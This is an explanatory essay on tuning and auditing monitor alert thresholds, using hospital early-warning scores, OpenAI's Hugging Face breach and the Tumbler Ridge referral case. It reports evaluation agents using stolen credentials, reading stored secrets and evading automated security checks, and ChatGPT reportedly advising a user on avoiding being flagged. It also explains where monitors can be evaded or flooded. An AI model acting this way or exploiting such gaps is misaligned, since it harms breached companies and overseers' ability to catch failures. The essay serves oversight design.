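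On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The headline goes further than OpenAI, which says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but not that this response would have prevented the breach.

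### Pause unless the alert is false

After the incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to more of its research work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor identifies worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

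Under the new rule, reviewers act on an alert unless they can show that nothing is wrong, whereas before they had to show that something was wrong before acting. In an invented example, staff receive 100 severe alerts, of which ten are real. In half an hour they confirm six of the real ones, correctly clear 60 of the false ones, and remain unsure about the other 34, of which four are real.

| What staff do when unsure | Runs paused | Real failures stopped | Unnecessary pauses |
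|---|---|---|---|
| Let the run continue | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Pause the run | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The new default stops four more failures but adds 30 unnecessary pauses, or 7.5 for each extra failure stopped. By the cost rule, it is worth using if a missed failure is more than 7.5 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. Pausing an evaluation wastes some computing time and annoys researchers, whereas a break-in at another company can't be undone, so the new default looks easy to justify here. It would be harder to justify for a service that customers depend on constantly.

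The rule helps only if staff treat an explained alert differently from a false one. On 27 June, responders could explain what had caused the alert, but the network probing was real, so the rule, applied strictly, would have required a pause. A tired responder might instead record "caused by an evaluation" as a false positive, which would lead to the same decision that responders made that day.

Only severe alerts page staff, so the severity threshold now determines which cases get the cautious treatment. OpenAI is still developing a framework for severity levels. If it sets the threshold too low, staff could be paged so often that they start clearing alerts hastily, especially since clearing an alert is the only way to keep an experiment running.

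Staff must also be able to find and stop the right activity. The 19 July alert was about unusual account behaviour, and responders only later connected it to the evaluation. OpenAI says it is building tools to halt evaluations by type, and a system to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. That system would apply the cautious default even when the reviewer is asleep or has missed the alert.

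OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after its researchers had learned what the agents did and used that knowledge to improve their detection of the behaviour. The researchers do not say how many false pages the same monitor would have sent during those weeks.

Even if OpenAI's estimate is right, paging staff earlier might not have changed the outcome. Staff had received a correct alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue. The claim that the new system would have prevented the incident therefore depends at least as much on the pause rule as on the monitor, but the estimate covers only the monitor.

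Some evidence suggests that human reviewers would have had a fair view of what the agents did. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, independently assessed the agents' behaviour and found that they evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. Models that tried harder to deceive people would make the same 30-minute judgement much more difficult.

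### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

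Most of this sequence comes from a letter to the Canadian government by O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy. She wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found that employees had considered alerting the authorities. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy memo by Owen and Hayes (2026), adds that company leaders decided the conversations did not meet the standard. Concerned employees could raise the case but someone else decided, much as a worried nurse at the Mayo Clinic could call a senior clinician but not make them come.

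Reviewers confirmed that the user had broken the rules and imposed a serious penalty, so it would be misleading to call this an ignored alert. They declined to take a further step, which had a higher threshold.

Two thresholds make sense under the cost rule. A mistaken ban takes away someone's access to a chatbot and can be reversed on appeal, while a mistaken referral can bring armed police to a person's home. The same evidence might therefore justify a ban but not a referral.

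But the ban also made the user harder to monitor. It closed the account in which OpenAI had noticed the danger, and the user had a second account that OpenAI's system for detecting people who return after a ban did not identify. The company discovered that account only after the police had released the attacker's name. This is a severe form of the selective labels problem, because after the ban OpenAI had no reliable way to learn whether its decision about the police had been right.

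### The referral standard before and after

At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred users to the police when a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, as 1News (2026) reported. OpenAI's current criterion, in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), keeps the words "imminent and credible" but changes what can satisfy them.

| | June 2025 | After the change |
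|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Evidence of a plan | Reviewers found no credible and imminent planning | The user need not discuss the target, means and timing |
| Difficult cases | Employees and company leaders discussed the account | Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess them |
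| Tumbler Ridge account | Ban without a referral | OpenAI says it would refer the account |

O'Leary says work on the criteria began several months before her letter of 26 February, so it seems to have started before the attack. Before any referral to the police, trained staff assess the flagged account in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Only a small part of what the monitor flags reaches the police.

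The statement that OpenAI would refer the same account today is hard to evaluate because O'Leary wrote it 16 days after the attack, when everyone knew what the user had gone on to do. Applying the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025 and counting the referrals would be more informative. The change would add few referrals if the new criteria caught this account and five others, but if they caught 5,000 others, OpenAI would be sending the police a much less selective list.

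### Arguments over a lower threshold

David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, wanted technology companies to have a legal duty to report conversations about causing harm. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (2026) reports that he compared them to a person who overhears such a conversation and naturally calls the emergency number. The comparison has moral force, but it leaves out the difference in scale between one overheard conversation and those of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users.

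Suppose 100 of 500 million users are planning serious violence. A referral process with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would correctly refer 80 people and wrongly refer 50,000, so about one referral in 600 would concern someone planning serious violence. These numbers are invented, but the base rate would be very low in any realistic version.

The cost rule still favours the referrals if failing to refer an attacker is more than 625 times as bad as wrongly referring an innocent person. A harder objection is that police officers would become the overloaded reviewers, with tens of thousands of cases and no easy way to find the 80 that matter. A referral also prevents an attack only if the police can find the person and have legal grounds to act.

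Michael Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. He says the same duty could extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, so people could face police investigations over private writing. In the CityNews report, the historian Heidi Tworek says that many people say they will kill someone without meaning it, and that excessive reporting could lead to the policing of vulnerable groups.

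These objections are strongest against a broad duty to report any talk of violence. They are weaker against OpenAI's actual change, which lets experts refer someone who seems dangerous but has not named a time and place. Requiring all three details of a plan would miss anyone who kept one private. The disagreement is partly about how well experts can recognise danger without those details, and OpenAI has published no evidence on this.

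The number of referrals to law enforcement suggests that the threshold is still high. OpenAI made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). This is a little over two a day worldwide, or at most about one for every million users. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and no breakdown by country or result, so it isn't possible to tell from the total whether the new criteria increased referrals.

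By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many per quarter. Software can recognise known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, but reviewers have to infer from ambiguous words whether a person intends to attack someone.

Some referrals seem to have identified dangerous people. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

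A Brazilian case is less clear. The authorities held a farmer for 54 days, accused of discussing killing his son and attacking police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If no attack follows an arrest, outsiders can't easily tell whether the referral prevented one or the person would never have acted.

### What later inquiries can settle

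The British Columbia government has sued OpenAI, as have victims and their families. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police, and Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The apology and changed policy show that the company regrets the outcome, but they do not establish what its reviewers should have concluded from the evidence in June 2025.

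British Columbia's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June 2026 and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its responses could influence behaviour. It may reveal much about the conversations without settling whether the referral decision was reasonable.

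The magazine Mother Jones has since published more of the conversations. Its September report said that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). But some of the published exchanges may have taken place after the June 2025 review or in the second account, so reviewers may never have seen them.

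In October, the FBI accused a man in Washington state of conspiring with the attacker, alleging that the two had spent months discussing the attack on the messaging platform Discord. If the allegation is true, Discord's records may have contained much of the planning that OpenAI's reviewers looked for and did not find. A lower threshold at OpenAI would not have given its reviewers access to those messages.

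### Judging decisions by their outcomes

The public knows about Tumbler Ridge and the Hugging Face breach because they ended badly. When a reviewer reads an angry conversation and correctly decides not to call the police, nobody publishes the decision. Correct dismissals like this probably far outnumber the mistakes.

One notorious miss is weak evidence about the quality of a review process. Suppose the accounts of ten future attackers reach reviewers over several years. If the reviewers have a 90% chance of referring each account, they have a 65% chance of missing at least one. If they have only a 10% chance of referring each account, they are almost certain to miss at least one. At least one miss is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the bad process as under the good one.

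Geist argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it, even though a referral would have been better in hindsight. This seems right for a prediction about a person, where a careful reviewer will sometimes be wrong. But following a badly designed process would be no defence. Geist recognises that the public needs to know the standards to judge them, and he calls for companies to disclose their policies and the number of reports they make to the authorities.

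The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise based on what staff knew at the time. Agents were already misusing an internal service while responders investigated, so staff didn't have to predict what a stranger might do eight months later. Pausing the evaluation would have harmed nobody. But to judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month. If security evaluations set off the same tool every day, letting one continue may have been routine, and the rule would be more at fault than the people on duty.

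OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of account bans. Even those counts would not be enough to estimate the reviewers' sensitivity, which would also require a sample of dismissed cases and their outcomes.

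## How should a threshold be set, checked and changed after deployment?

A developer can first run the monitor without sending alerts, then choose a threshold based on the consequences of errors and the staff available, test it with reviewers, and keep measuring after alerts go live. Hospital and AI cases partly support each step, but no study covered so far compares the whole procedure with a simpler one.

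### From silent running to live alerts

In a silent run, the monitor scores real sessions but nobody receives its alerts, as in the Mass General Brigham test of the second Epic model. The developer learns how many alerts each threshold would raise and, if staff determine what actually happened in enough sessions, how many of those alerts would have been correct. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes that staff use to judge the monitor.

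The developer needs about 60 known failures in the run to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way. The company with 100,000 sessions and 20 failures a day would have that many in three days, but a company with 1,000 sessions a day and the same failure rate would need about ten months. Both would also have to find the failures by some means other than the monitor.

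A developer can't let an agent do serious damage just to collect data unaffected by alerts. It therefore works best to run a new monitor silently while an older one still raises alerts. The older monitor's alerts will then affect some of the outcomes, as they may have at the Birmingham hospital.

In the second step, the cost rule sets the lowest risk worth acting on, and staff time limits how many alerts can be read. Suppose three reviewers each have six hours a day and need five minutes per alert. They can read 216 alerts a day, enough for the strict threshold's 112 but not the loose threshold's 1,018. If the cost rule favours the loose threshold, the company has to hire more reviewers, improve the score or accept the extra misses from a stricter threshold.

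Planning for alert volume has to account for the busiest days as well as the average one. Forster, Housley and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the discriminative value of Early Warning Scores*, calculated how many referrals the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) would have generated for the senior doctor on call for a group of respiratory wards. The median was 38 a day, but the worst day had 158.

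The third step is a trial with reviewers, because they may miss a larger share of failures as alerts increase. The company could randomly assign shifts to two thresholds, mix known failures into the sessions, and compare how many the monitor and reviewers catch together. With about 40 known failures among the alerts at each threshold, the trial would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference if reviewers caught 80% of them at one threshold and 50% at the other.

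### Control charts after launch

A good threshold can become unsuitable if a model update shifts all the scores or customers start using the model for something new. The developer can check for these changes with a control chart, which tracks a running statistic and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit. The alarm applies to the monitoring process as a whole, so a person still has to find the cause.

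One common version, the CUSUM chart, adds up small departures from the usual level so that a lasting change becomes visible. Suppose reviewers normally confirm 12 alerts a day. Each day, the company subtracts the number confirmed from 10 and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The total normally stays near zero. If confirmations fall to seven a day, the total grows by about three a day and passes a limit of 15 in five or six days.

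A simpler rule, which raises an alert on any day with four or fewer confirmations, would take about as long as the CUSUM chart to detect a drop. But if confirmations are independent random events, the simpler rule would raise a false alert about every four months, compared with every two years or more for the CUSUM chart.

The drawback is that a fall in confirmations could mean the model has improved, the monitor has got worse or the reviewers are tired. Separate charts for the number of alerts, the dismissal rate and the share of planted test cases caught would help to tell these causes apart.

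### Tiers and persistence

A score just above a single cut-off gets the same response as the highest possible score. Tiered thresholds, like those in NEWS2, allow stronger responses to higher scores. With two thresholds, the AI company could pause sessions that score above the higher one and queue those that score between the two for later review.

That queue would contain 906 sessions a day and six failures. If staff read 100 of them at random, they would find at least one failure on about half the days. The middle tier would therefore prevent little harm, but the company would learn from it what the strict threshold misses. Each extra tier adds a boundary to tune, and staff may think they can ignore alerts in the lower tiers.

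Another option is to raise an alert only if the signal persists. Suppose an hourly check flags 1% of readings when the system is working properly and 90% when it is failing. If errors were independent, requiring two flags in a row would reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and sensitivity from 90% to 81%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

A persistence rule also delays every correct alert by at least one reading. The delay matters little for drift, which develops over days, but it makes the rule useless for catching an agent that deletes a database with one command, because there may be no second signal to wait for.

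### A score adapted to respiratory patients

Patients with chronic lung disease can reach an early-warning threshold on an ordinary day, and a customer's weekly security tests can trigger alerts every time. A hospital or company can give such patients or customers their own score or threshold.

Nottingham's hospitals used an adapted early-warning score that left out oxygen saturation, graded the amount of extra oxygen and added urine output. Forster and colleagues compared how well this score and NEWS predicted death within 24 hours, using 236,840 sets of observations from 8,812 respiratory admissions.

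| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 7 or more | 68.5% | 91.2% |
| Adapted score, 6 or more | 41.9% | 98.2% |
| Adapted score, 4 or more | 63.3% | 93.6% |
| Adapted score, 3 or more | 76.7% | 88.2% |

The first two rows show the thresholds at which each protocol required a referral to the senior doctor. At these thresholds, the adapted score's specificity was seven percentage points higher than that of NEWS, but its sensitivity was 27 points lower. It led to a median of five referrals a day, compared with 38 for NEWS. The size of that reduction is uncertain, because the published share of observations that reached 7 on NEWS (about 6%) implies only around half of those 38 referrals.

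Forster and colleagues attribute the difference to the thresholds rather than the scores, and their figures support this. A straight line between the adapted score's results at thresholds of 3 and 4 passes within half a percentage point of the NEWS result at 7. The hospital could have got nearly the same trade-off by changing the threshold on either score.

The comparison may also understate the adapted score's performance, because staff were responding to it at the time. When a referral saved a patient, the correct warning counted as a false alarm, while deaths that the score failed to predict still counted as misses.

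Other work on lung patients supports the same conclusion. *A validation of the National Early Warning Score to predict outcome* tested two scores adjusted for chronically low oxygen. Both had higher specificity and positive predictive value than NEWS, but neither was better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived.

*Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, a review of 12 studies, is more encouraging. In 11 of them, a modified NEWS2 predicted at least one outcome better than the original, though that is easy to achieve when a study tests several outcomes. Some of the changes added information, such as trends in the readings, which can improve a score in a way that a new cut-off can't.

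If a score gave a calibrated risk within every group, and errors had the same consequences in each, a rule that weighs false alarms against missed failures would set the same risk threshold for everyone. Separate thresholds on a raw score are useful mainly because the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. But each group's threshold must then be set using data on fewer failures, so it is harder to set accurately. If customers who run security tests get a threshold that triggers fewer alerts, attackers also have a reason to break into one of their accounts.

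A hospital or company can instead keep the score unchanged and change the response. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score* suggests this for patients at risk of respiratory failure, because the separate oxygen scale did not improve detection for them. The AI company could similarly send alerts about the security-testing customer to a reviewer who knows its schedule, without making them harder to trigger.

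### Ranking cases for a fixed review budget

In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) argue for abandoning alert thresholds when there is a great deal of varied data. Their research group, Delphi at Carnegie Mellon University, checks up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. It first tried alerts for figures far from their recent average. There were tens of thousands of these alerts a day, so reviewers gave up on them and browsed the data by hand, guided partly by the news.

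One objection to alert thresholds is that they need constant tuning, and people tune them to match what reviewers expect. The alerts then catch more of the problems reviewers already know about and miss unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who sees only dull alerts also can't tell whether little is going wrong or the threshold is badly set.

Delphi's replacement ranks data by how far it departs from what the system predicts. Reviewers work down the list and stop when they think further reading isn't worthwhile. They can filter the list, compare neighbouring regions and record how serious each event is. During a three-month evaluation, they recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before.

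Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the previous system, and five or six times as fast as with a bare version of the ranked list. Reviewers using the bare list were therefore about ten times as fast as with the previous system, and the improved interface probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

Joshi and colleagues call the old system alert-based, but by then reviewers were browsing by hand. The result therefore shows that a ranked list is much faster than browsing, but not that it is better than well-tuned alerts. There were only three reviewers, and reviewers also helped design the new system. Nobody measured how many events they missed. They made no corrections to their records during the evaluation, but either the records were right or nobody found the mistakes.

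Ranking gives reviewers a predictable workload, but the score of the lowest-ranked session they read varies from day to day. Suppose the AI company reads the 112 highest-scoring sessions every day, and one day there are 100 failures instead of 20. The strict threshold would raise about 160 alerts, 60 of them real. Staff limited to 112 sessions would leave 48 of those unread on a day when they needed to read more. The company could guard against this by paging someone about any score above a very high level, however many sessions staff have already read.

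### When dismissals become training labels

Developers often improve a monitor by training it on reviewers' past decisions. In the 100,000-session example, the reviewer at the loose threshold each day confirms 14.4 real failures and about 50 false alerts, and wrongly dismisses 3.6 real failures. If the company uses those decisions as training labels, about 78% of the sessions labelled as failures will be sound. The new monitor would learn mainly to recognise sessions that look bad to this reviewer.

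A monitor that flagged exactly the sessions the reviewer had confirmed would score 100% for both sensitivity and precision against the reviewer's labels, but its true sensitivity would be 72% and its true precision 22%. If the same reviewer then judged its alerts, the agreement would seem to confirm those scores.

The company can reduce the problem by recording an uncertain dismissal as "unknown" and training only on cases someone has checked against other evidence, such as server records. A second person could also label a random sample of sessions without seeing the score or the first decision. That sample should include unflagged sessions, because otherwise every failure the monitor missed would be labeled as sound in the training data.

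### When a successful response hides the failure

Outcomes can mislead as badly as reviewers' labels. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) gives the example of TREWS, the sepsis warning system, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care alone. Once clinicians respond to the alert with extra treatment, nobody can observe what would have happened under standard care alone.

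Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) work through a similar case in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. A model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and clinicians can book a follow-up appointment to prevent it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without an appointment, and an appointment halves the risk.

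| Flagged patients given an appointment | Patients who return | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40% |
| 80 | 24 | 24% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |

The model is equally good in every row, but it appears to get worse as clinicians come to trust it and book more appointments. A hospital that responded by raising the threshold would take appointments away from patients who were benefiting from them.

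One remedy is to give more weight to the patients who had no appointment. If clinicians had chosen the 80 patients at random, eight of the other 20 would return, and counting each of those 20 five times would give the true figure of 40%. But clinicians tend not to give appointments to patients who seem safe. The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and if every kind of patient has some chance of going without an appointment. Feng and colleagues point out that the second condition is harder to meet when the model is accurate, because clinicians follow the model more closely.

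The hospital could instead assign appointments partly at random, so it wouldn't have to guess how clinicians chose. Feng and colleagues compared both approaches in a simulation in which the model's accuracy suddenly fell. They combined each with three kinds of control chart: one for overall predictive values, one for predictive values within chosen groups, and one for predictions that were too confident in any group.

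In 12 simulated situations, a chart that ignored the effect of appointments was the fastest to detect a decline when the model got worse for everyone, partly because appointments had already lowered the model's apparent predictive value. In other situations, it could be among the slowest. Among the charts that allowed for appointments, the one that tracked overconfident predictions was consistently the best at detecting the decline.

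Randomisation helped detection when the model had got worse at predicting outcomes for patients with appointments, but slowed it when the problem affected patients without appointments, because randomisation left fewer such patients. These results come from one simulated case, so they are better evidence that the choice of chart matters than that any one chart is best.

When reviewers stop an agent or ban a user, the company can't see whether harm would have followed. It can avoid part of this problem by judging the attempt instead of the harm. An agent that tried to use a stolen password misbehaved, even if a reviewer stopped it. Predictions of what a user will do are harder to check after a ban. For minor alerts, the company could intervene in a random share of cases and compare the outcomes with those of the other cases, but no responsible company would do this with a possible attack.

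### Finding the failures that nobody flagged

The most direct way to estimate missed failures is to audit unflagged sessions at random. When n audits find nothing, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about 3 ÷ n. This follows from asking which rate r would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose the company audits 3,000 unflagged sessions at the loose threshold and finds no failures. The failure rate among unflagged sessions could still be 0.1%. With 98,982 unflagged sessions a day, that would mean about 99 missed failures. The monitor catches 18 a day, so its sensitivity could be as low as 18 ÷ (18 + 99), or 15%.

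Establishing a sensitivity of at least 80% in this way would take about 66,000 clean audits. At 100 a day, they would take almost two years, and the model would probably change in that time. Even a monitor that missed only two failures a day would probably fail, because 66,000 audits would find at least one missed failure about three times in four.

These figures also assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit on missed failures rises from 99 a day to about 124, and the lowest plausible sensitivity falls to 13%.

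Auditors will usually find more failures per hour among sessions just below the threshold. But concentrating on them leaves fewer audits for lower-scoring sessions, where an agent that is good at looking harmless would be. Suppose the company spends 1,000 of its 3,000 audits on the 2,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions, and the other 2,000 on the remaining 97,000 or so. Even if those 2,000 audits find no failures, the larger group could still contain about 145 a day.

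Planted cases give a much more precise estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, but only for the kinds of failure planted. If the company inserts 50 known failures of one kind and the monitor flags 45, its sensitivity to that kind is probably between 78% and 97%. Because the test reveals little about kinds that nobody thought to plant, someone other than the monitor's designers should write some of the cases, and the company should exclude a few kinds of failure from all tuning.

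Planted cases can also test the reviewer, if they look like ordinary alerts and can't cause real damage. Adding 20 test cases a day to the loose threshold's 1,018 alerts would raise the share that show a failure, real or planted, from 1.8% to 3.7%. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the tests could improve the performance they measure. The company would then have to keep planting cases to keep the benefit.

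Reports from people can reveal kinds of failure that neither the monitor nor the test designers expected. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The monitors therefore caught at most 61.7%, and a smaller share if some incidents went unnoticed. The incidents probably include ordinary service faults, so the figure is not an estimate of how well monitors detect misbehaving models.

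### Designing the override

Besides the power to intervene, reviewers need a clearly assigned role and training for it. Gaube and colleagues recommend both, along with a slower layer of oversight that looks for patterns across many cases. For a monitor, staff in that layer could use the record of overrides to decide whether to change the threshold.

That record needs to include the reviewer's reasons. A later reader can see what the reviewer checked from "Customer approved the access, confirmed by phone", but not from "false positive". The company can also group dismissals by reason and recheck a whole group if one dismissal in it turns out to be wrong. But recording reasons for the 954 daily dismissals at the loose threshold would take more than two and a half hours at ten seconds each, and a tired reviewer might choose the first reason on the menu. The company might therefore require a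 written reason only when a reviewer dismisses a serious alert or escalates without an alert.

A second review of dismissals catches some mistakes but takes considerable extra work. Suppose a second reviewer, as accurate as the first, rereads all 954 dismissals, and the two reviewers' errors are independent.

| | One reviewer | Second review of every dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 14.4 | 17.3 |
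| Sensitivity | 72% | 86% |
| False alarms acted on | 50 | 98 |
| Alerts read | 1,018 | 1,972 |

The second reviewer catches about three more failures a day, and each one takes more than 300 extra readings. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers relied on the same misleading log. A company could get much of the benefit with fewer readings by rechecking only the dismissals with the highest scores and a small random sample of the others. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision, because otherwise they may simply approve it.

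Alerts also need a deadline, after which they pass to someone else. If nobody answers, the system has to continue or stop by default. OpenAI chose to pause after 30 minutes for its most severe alerts, but the best default depends on how often alerts are right. At the strict threshold there are about eight false alerts for each real one, so stopping makes sense if letting a failure continue is more than about eight times as bad as an unnecessary stop. At the loose threshold, letting a failure continue would have to be about 56 times as bad.

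An attacker could exploit either default for unanswered alerts. If the alerts expire and sessions continue, an attacker can flood the queue and wait. If unanswered alerts stop the session, someone who learns how to trigger them can shut down other people's work. Stopping is also safe only when the task can wait. An agent tidying a database can usually pause overnight, but one controlling a building's ventilation may need to hand over to a person or a simpler program.

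### What the 2026 reviews recommend

There is little evidence that the large body of advice on monitoring works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool.

| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
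| Evaluation in live use | 9 |

Of the 45 without an evaluation, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of companies that make monitoring tools. Only two of the 24 offline or controlled evaluations studied people using the monitor. Most evaluations measured technical results such as accuracy or speed, and few measured the effect on staff or the organisation. The evidence was weakest for generative AI.

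Setting thresholds was among the most widely covered techniques in the review, yet engineers complained of false and badly prioritised alerts. According to Naveed and colleagues, developers still lack a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms, merge alerts from the same fault, or carry thresholds over when a model changes. The difficulty reported by the most sources was finding the cause of a problem, which existing tools do much less well than detecting one.

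Their recommendations cover six areas: designing monitors, tracing faults across the parts of a system, checking indirect measures against real outcomes, choosing corrective responses, evaluating monitors in live use, and improving how organisations run them. Checking indirect measures matters particularly for thresholds because a monitor that tracks changes in a model's inputs can raise an alert when the model is still accurate, or raise none while the model gets worse.

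Sidhu and colleagues focus on what happens after a failure. They recommend common standards for monitoring and reporting, and propose guidelines and a reporting template. They also want monitors to preserve the context of an incident, including changes in an agent's permissions and the decisions of people who approved or escalated its work. An investigator needs that record to determine whether the failure came from a badly set threshold or a reviewer's mistaken override.

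They also point out that AI has no widely adopted system for sharing near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely. A near miss in AI monitoring might be an agent that a reviewer stopped before it caused damage, or a wrongly dismissed alert that caused none. Shared records would give developers realistic test cases to plant. The proposals are sensible, but the case for them rests mostly on gaps in current practice and experience in other industries, not on trials with AI developers.

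### Articles 14 and 72 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk AI systems, which include many uses in hiring, credit and education, and safety components of certain products. A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent doesn't count as high-risk just because it is powerful.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the overseers must be able to:

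- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs of failure;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a legal version of the "both must agree" rule. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

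Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must have a written plan and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still meets the act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider could use silent tests, control charts and audits of unflagged cases to meet this duty, but the article requires none of them. Neither article sets a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of alerts or a time limit for responding to an alert.

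An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and the later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice its duties depend on the same dates.

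A related provision, Article 73, requires providers to report serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. If a reviewer stops a high-risk system just before it injures someone, the provider may have nothing to report, although it could learn more about the system's threshold from that case than from a month of ordinary alerts.
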